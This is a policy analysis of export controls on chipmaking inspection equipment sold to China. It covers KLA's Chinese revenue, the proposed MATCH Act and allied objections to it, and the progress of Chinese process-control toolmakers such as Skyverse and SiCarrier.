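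Without this support, a fab could keep some tools running longer than others. Optical inspection tools have lasers and sensors that a Chinese repair shop would struggle to replace.

### What Japan and the Netherlands control

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own export control list in July 2023. One was equipment for inspecting EUV masks, which is Lasertec's speciality. Chinese fabs have little use for this equipment at present.

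The Dutch export rules of 2023 covered lithography and some deposition equipment. In April 2025 the Netherlands extended them to certain measuring and inspection tools, so ASML needed a national licence to export some of its overlay and electron-beam machines.

Japan and the Netherlands mainly control listed items, whoever buys them. Neither has an equivalent of the American rule requiring a licence for everything supplied to an advanced fab, including ordinary equipment and spare parts. A Japanese electron microscope that measures line width might therefore go to a fab that could not legally buy a comparable American tool. The exemption in the December 2024 rule widens this gap, because the United States gave up jurisdiction over Japanese and Dutch tools on the assumption that those countries would restrict them. The gap may be smaller in practice than in law, because case-by-case licensing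 can be very restrictive and governments rarely publish refusals.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026 to close that gap. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, offered a revised text to the House Foreign Affairs Committee later that month. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), proposed in June for the annual defence bill, is a similar version and contains two kinds of ban.

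One control would apply country-wide, requiring a licence to send "key chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, with refusal presumed. Existing foreign-owned fabs would be exempt. The equipment list would have to include everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002 and most of the older immersion lithography machines in 3B993. KLA's optical wafer inspection tools would not be included automatically, but agencies would have to review the market each year and add any equipment that China does not produce in high volume with comparable capabilities. The most demanding optical inspection tools would be strong candidates. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), the April text, directed agencies to compare Chinese machines with those of "the global market leader", which in most of process control is KLA.

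The other ban applies to particular facilities and covers equipment of every kind. It covers Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips, all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, and three chipmakers that the June text identifies by reference to the 2023 defence act: SMIC and the memory makers ChangXin and Yangtze Memory. This ban could cost KLA more than the country-wide list because it may reach the mature fabs of those three firms. The text is unclear on this because it covers any facility "of any entity" in the group "that is restricted" by US controls on 1 January 2026, and "restricted" could describe either the company or the individual fab. If it describes the company, KLA would lose the case-by-case treatment that some SMIC sites still have.

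Chinese toolmakers are a smaller market, but they matter to the policy because they need accurate inspection tools to find out what their own etching and deposition machines do to a wafer. Cutting off their access would therefore slow their work on other kinds of equipment as well.

The June text would also require a licence for servicing at all these facilities. Baumgartner defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, training, software updates and "process adjustments", which covers much of the work KLA's engineers do for customers after installing a machine.

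The bill would give allies time to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their companies, using jurisdiction over tools that contain any American content or chips made with American technology. The April and June texts both gave allies 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension. The version under discussion by late November gave them 150 days, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). This is the attractive part of the bill for KLA because its Japanese, Dutch and Israeli rivals would lose the same Chinese customers.

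### The allies' objection and the defence bill

The Dutch government objects most strongly, mainly on behalf of ASML. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online collects these statements approvingly in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), but other reports describe the Dutch position the same way.

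Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, overstated the case for the bill in April when he said that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips". Chinese fabs make large numbers of mature chips, and SMIC makes some advanced ones. The sponsors have a better argument in the June text, whose stated aims include preventing gaps in controls and ensuring "a level global playing field", so that allied companies do not take over the orders that American firms give up. The text also lets the United States lift its controls on any ally that adopts equivalent ones.

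This does not fully answer the Dutch, who object to Washington making the decision as well as to the decision itself. An offer to negotiate for 150 days before one side imposes its own terms is a weak form of agreement. But the Dutch objection does not show that the gap is harmless, and by licensing inspection tools itself, the Netherlands has already accepted that some of them should not go to China freely. The United States also runs a practical risk, because allied toolmakers that expect more such orders have a reason to design American parts out of their machines, which would slowly reduce the reach of the foreign direct product rules.

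In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures, removing the last obstacle among congressional leaders. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this "a significant endorsement".

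Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three bills but had not yet released the final text. According to the article, negotiators had also softened the servicing provision, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. The effect of that change depends on the standard for granting permission. The June text already used licences for servicing, but agencies were expected to review applications with a presumption of refusal, which is close to a ban for a fab waiting for a spare part.

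## KLA's revenue from China and China's attempts to replace its tools

The fourth premise of the chokepoint claim is that China cannot replace these tools soon. China's share of KLA's revenue is often cited in arguments about this premise, but it is a poor guide to how much China depends on KLA. The share reached 43% in the fiscal year to June 2024 and had dropped to about 24% by early 2026. It measures how much KLA could lose, and it can change even when China's need for the tools does not. For example, if TSMC doubled its orders, China's share would fall, but Chinese fabs would still need KLA as much as before.

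### The rise and fall of Chinese sales

KLA's *Form 10-Q* (2025) gives China's share of revenue for fiscal 2023 to 2025, and OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*, a compilation of company data, gives the quarterly dollar amounts. The other shares below are those amounts divided by KLA's total revenue.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of KLA's total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 (to June) | $1.83 billion | 26% |
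| Fiscal 2022 | $2.66 billion | 29% |
| Fiscal 2023 | $2.87 billion | 27% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $4.21 billion | 43% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $4.04 billion | 33% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.27 billion | 39% |
| October–December 2025 | $0.99 billion | 30% |
| January–March 2026 | $0.83 billion | 24% |

KLA counts revenue by where it ships the goods, so these figures include the Korean-owned fabs in China.

China's share of KLA's revenue jumped in fiscal 2024 because sales to China rose by 47% while sales to the rest of the world fell by 27%, from about $7.6 billion to $5.6 billion. Even if sales to China had stayed flat, its share would have climbed to 34%.

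*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, helps explain why the two moved in opposite directions. Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped orders left over from 2021 and 2022 to China because customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023. Chinese companies were also building many fabs for mature chips, and they could equip these fabs without a licence.

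Stockpiling probably added to KLA's revenue from China, although the clearest evidence of it concerns lithography. Chinese orders for one model of ASML lithography machine nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, after the Netherlands restricted more advanced models. It is hard to tell how much of KLA's growth came from stockpiling, because the accounts don't distinguish tools bought early from tools bought on time.

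China's share of KLA's revenue later fell from 42% in the first quarter of 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because sales elsewhere grew. Sales to China fell by 17%, from $997 million to $830 million, while sales to everyone else rose by about 90%. If sales to China had held steady, the share would still have fallen to 28%, so growth elsewhere explains about four-fifths of the drop.

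Over the last two quarters in the table, however, KLA's sales in China fell by 35%, which accounts for more than half of the drop in China's share over that period. *KLA Beat Across the Board*, from the investor newsletter handsoff (2026), describes China's share as unchanged in January–March 2026, but it had been 30% the quarter before. Sales in China in January–March were still 5% higher than a year earlier. They vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so a fall over two quarters doesn't establish a trend.

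KLA's total revenue reached $4.14 billion in July–September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026). Chinese sales of $830 million would have been only 20% of that, but KLA's Chinese sales may well have recovered. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that China's share of revenue rebounded from 26% to 35% that quarter at Lam Research, which sells etching and deposition tools to many of the same fabs.

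### What the controls have cost KLA

KLA has estimated how much revenue it would lose from each main round of export controls. In October 2022, it told investors to expect a loss of $600 million to $900 million in 2023, but its Chinese revenue rose from $2.95 billion in calendar 2022 to $3.41 billion in 2023. After the December 2024 rule, it expected to lose about $500 million in 2025, give or take $100 million. Its Chinese revenue fell by about $420 million that year, to $4.01 billion.

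In October 2025, Patricia Miller's *KLA Corporation Stock (KLAC)* reported a further "$350M China hit". This was probably KLA's estimate for the rule on affiliates of listed companies, which BIS suspended a few weeks later.

KLA's China revenue in 2023 and 2025 doesn't show whether its estimates for those years were right. The company was estimating what it would lose compared with a world without the controls, and demand from unrestricted Chinese fabs was changing at the same time. That demand more than covered the loss in 2023. In 2025 some fabs may have finished a round of buying, which would have reduced sales even without the controls. KLA has also said that it had to return "substantial deposits" to Chinese customers because it could not get licences, which is firmer evidence of lost sales.

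KLA also makes up for some lost Chinese orders with orders from other countries. Asked in October 2022 about customers' plans in China, Rick Wallace said "it doesn't matter that much", because they would move the investment elsewhere. The committee quotes this as evidence that toolmakers can do without China. Wallace's reasoning applies to a multinational that can build its next fab in Singapore or Arizona, but less so to a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, whose orders KLA would lose unless other companies expanded to make the same chips.

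KLA can afford to lose Chinese revenue more easily than it could two years ago. Its quarterly revenue grew by $926 million in the year to September 2026, which is more than it earned in China in January–March. handsoff estimates that a fall in China's share from 24% to 15% would cut fiscal 2027 earnings per share by about 11%. That would hurt shareholders, but it would not threaten the company's research budget as losing 43% of revenue might have.

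### Who buys the tools in China

The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from KLA, Lam, Applied Materials, ASML and Tokyo Electron. The press release for its report, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), puts China at 41% of KLA's revenue in 2024. KLA's figure for fiscal 2024 is 43%, but its calendar-year share works out to 41%, so the two sources probably agree.

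State-owned companies account for a growing share of these sales. They bought $9.5 billion of equipment from the five toolmakers in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024, when they provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue. Each toolmaker, including KLA, more than doubled the share of its worldwide revenue that came from these state-owned companies.

Companies under US restrictions at the time provided only about 1% of KLA's revenue from 2022 to early 2025, compared with 4% for Lam. For ASML and Tokyo Electron combined, the figure was 9% in 2024. The committee counts a company as restricted if it, or a known parent or affiliate, is on the Entity List or on either of two lists of firms tied to China's military.

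But many of KLA's customers went on the lists after they had bought their tools. Companies on the lists by February 2025 provided 20% of KLA and Lam's combined 2024 revenue. The committee puts Lam's part at $3.7 billion, which leaves between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion for KLA, depending on rounding and which accounting year the committee used. That is between a quarter and a little over a third of KLA's sales in China.

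Five restricted chipmakers were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every toolmaker between 2022 and 2024: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker Yangtze Memory, and three firms that the committee links to Huawei (SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn). The United States added those three to the Entity List only in December 2024, so they equipped their fabs with KLA's machines legally. Anything further they buy from KLA now requires a licence.

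SMIC stayed a customer partly because BIS kept approving sales to it. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, one toolmaker, which it does not name, applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 to 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or sent back without a decision.

The size of these purchases shows that Chinese fabs prefer KLA's tools at the current price while they can get them. It doesn't show how the fabs would cope without them, which depends on the alternatives. The committee therefore goes too far when it infers dependence from the purchases, on the grounds that if China could get the equipment elsewhere or make it, "it would".

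### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Skyverse, based in Shenzhen, is the best-known Chinese specialist in process control. It sells tools for inspecting bare and patterned wafers and for measuring films, surface shape and overlay. Most of its established products serve mature nodes, around 28 nanometres and above. It has also shipped more sensitive bright-field and dark-field inspection tools to leading Chinese fabs for trials, an early step towards adoption.

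Jingce, of Wuhan, started out testing display panels and now makes tools that measure films and line shapes on chips and review defects with electron beams. It has told investors that customers have accepted some of its products for 7-nanometre production, and that it has delivered a bright-field inspection tool for 14 nanometres. RSIC, of Shanghai, is older and smaller, and focuses on optical tools that measure films and line shapes, mainly at 28 nanometres and above. Dongfang Jingyuan, of Beijing, makes electron-beam inspection tools and microscopes that measure line width.

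SiCarrier is KLA's newest Chinese rival and perhaps the most important. It belongs to Shenzhen's state holding company, works closely with Huawei, and in 2025 displayed a broad range of tools, including ones for optical inspection and overlay. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that it raised $2.8 billion in exchange for a quarter of one subsidiary. The same state owner controls the chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu. Both need tools, can't easily buy American ones, and can let SiCarrier's engineers learn on a working production line.

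A film-thickness tool described as "for 7 nanometres" is one that has passed a customer's tests on certain layers of a 7-nanometre process. That is a real achievement, but measuring film thickness is much easier than scanning a whole patterned wafer for 20-nanometre defects at production speed. Even for a bright-field inspection tool, the node label doesn't specify the smallest defect it can find, how many false alarms it raises or how many wafers it handles in an hour. A fab needs all three figures to decide whether the tool can replace KLA's.

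Revenue is a better test, because fabs do not keep buying tools that fail. Skyverse reported revenue of 1.38 billion yuan for 2024, about $190 million. Jingce's chip business brought in about 770 million yuan, or $107 million, including some sales of electrical testers. Their combined revenue was about $300 million, compared with KLA's $4.4 billion in China that year. KLA's research spending in one quarter is nearly twice Skyverse's 2024 revenue.

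Chinese toolmakers' share of China's process control market can only be estimated roughly. If Chinese customers buy the same mix from KLA as its other customers do, KLA earned about $3.1 billion in China in 2024 from process control equipment, excluding service. If that was two-thirds of the market, the whole market was about $4.7 billion, and Skyverse and Jingce had about 6% of it. Smaller Chinese makers might add one or two percentage points. The domestic share was about 2% in 2020, according to market research that Skyverse cited when it went public.

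Chinese makers of other tools have done much better. AMEC and Naura, the two main Chinese makers of etching machines, reported combined etching sales of more than 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) in 2024. That is about a third of what Lam earned in China from all its products, while sales from Skyverse and Jingce's chip business came to 7% of KLA's there. In cleaning, the Shanghai company ACM alone had more than twice their combined revenue. For all chipmaking equipment, the committee puts the domestic share at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020.

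Process control tools are harder to replace, partly because Chinese suppliers struggle to make the light sources, lenses and sensors these tools need. Process control also splits into many small product lines, so learning to measure film thickness does little to help a supplier build mask inspection tools.

New inspection machines are also hard to test. A fab can judge a new etching machine by measuring the wafers that come out of it, but to judge a new inspection machine, it needs a better inspection machine to find the defects the new one missed. Chinese fabs usually have a better one from KLA, so the KLA tools already in China help KLA's competitors develop theirs.

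### Pressure to buy local, and what happens without service

Beijing supports its toolmakers with money and purchasing rules. The committee counts about $100 billion across three rounds of the main state chip fund. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that the authorities were requiring chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when adding capacity, with some flexibility for advanced lines. Such a rule puts little pressure on KLA at first, because process control is only about a tenth of a fab's equipment spending. A fab can meet the target with Chinese etching, cleaning and deposition tools and still buy inspection tools from KLA. The pressure would increase if officials raised the target or set a separate one for each type of tool.

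China's best-documented countermeasures are export restrictions on materials. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, and that October it added five more, along with licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing them. It suspended the October measures under the November truce but kept the earlier ones. KLA says rare earths are critical to some of its components and cites estimates that China makes 93% of rare earth magnets.

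China could hurt KLA even if it bought nothing from the company, because a Chinese cutoff of magnets or optical materials would also delay the machines KLA builds for Taiwan and Korea. A Chinese ban on KLA's tools would be a weaker threat, because it would hurt Chinese fabs first.

Chinese fabs also depend on KLA for service. When the first export controls took effect in October 2022, KLA and Lam withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory and stopped supporting the equipment already there, according to press reports at the time. Yangtze Memory was set back, but it kept making chips and later brought out denser ones. So a fab with capable engineers and a store of parts can keep running for years without its suppliers, at least if it already has a full set of tools.

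That is evidence against the committee's prediction that China's advanced production would "grind to a halt" without foreign equipment, but it does not show that service is unimportant. Yangtze Memory could still buy from Japanese and European suppliers, and memory chips tolerate defects better than large processors do. An inspection tool can also lose sensitivity gradually as its lamp and optics age. The fab then detects fewer defects, and its engineers may mistake this for an improvement in production.

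### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in November 2024 that export controls push China to replace American tools in its factories. Before the controls, a Chinese fab had little reason to risk its yield on an unproven local machine. Once Washington could cut off parts and service at short notice, relying on American tools also became risky, so fabs had reason to qualify local ones as insurance. Local toolmakers then get orders, production data and money to develop their next models. KLA similarly warns investors that the controls may make it easier for Chinese competitors to "take market share from us". KLA has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the mechanism is plausible.

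The House Select Committee on the CCP replies that Beijing decided on self-reliance long before 2022. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for domestic immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. On this view, China will replace foreign tools as soon as it can, whatever Washington does, and selling it tools in the meantime only helps it do so.

The reply is right about the government's aims, but the CSIS argument is mainly about what fab managers do. For years, managers kept buying foreign tools even though Beijing wanted them to buy local ones. A 2015 policy explains the subsidies, but not why a manager would accept a worse inspection tool in 2023.

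Skyverse's revenue rose from 238 million yuan in 2020 to 509 million in 2022, or about 46% a year, mostly before the US export rule of October 2022. Over the next two years it grew by about 65% a year. Substitution was therefore well under way before the main controls and sped up afterwards. The controls probably caused some of the acceleration, but China was also building fabs at a record pace, and every toolmaker's sales grew, including KLA's.

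The comparison with etching suggests that technical difficulty matters more than Beijing's ambitions or Washington's rules. Chinese makers of etching and inspection tools have had the same government behind them, and the American rule on advanced fabs covers both kinds of tool. Yet the etching toolmakers now sell on a scale comparable to their American rival's, while the inspection toolmakers have perhaps 6% to 8% of their home market.

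The committee also argues that broad controls would slow Chinese toolmakers, because narrow controls let them replace foreign machines one type at a time while fabs keep running on imports. That argument holds only if fabs shrink or close when they lose foreign tools. If they stay open, as Yangtze Memory did, a ban on KLA's tools would give Skyverse and SiCarrier most of the market at once. The two companies would gain the production experience they have so far lacked, though their customers would have worse tools for some years.
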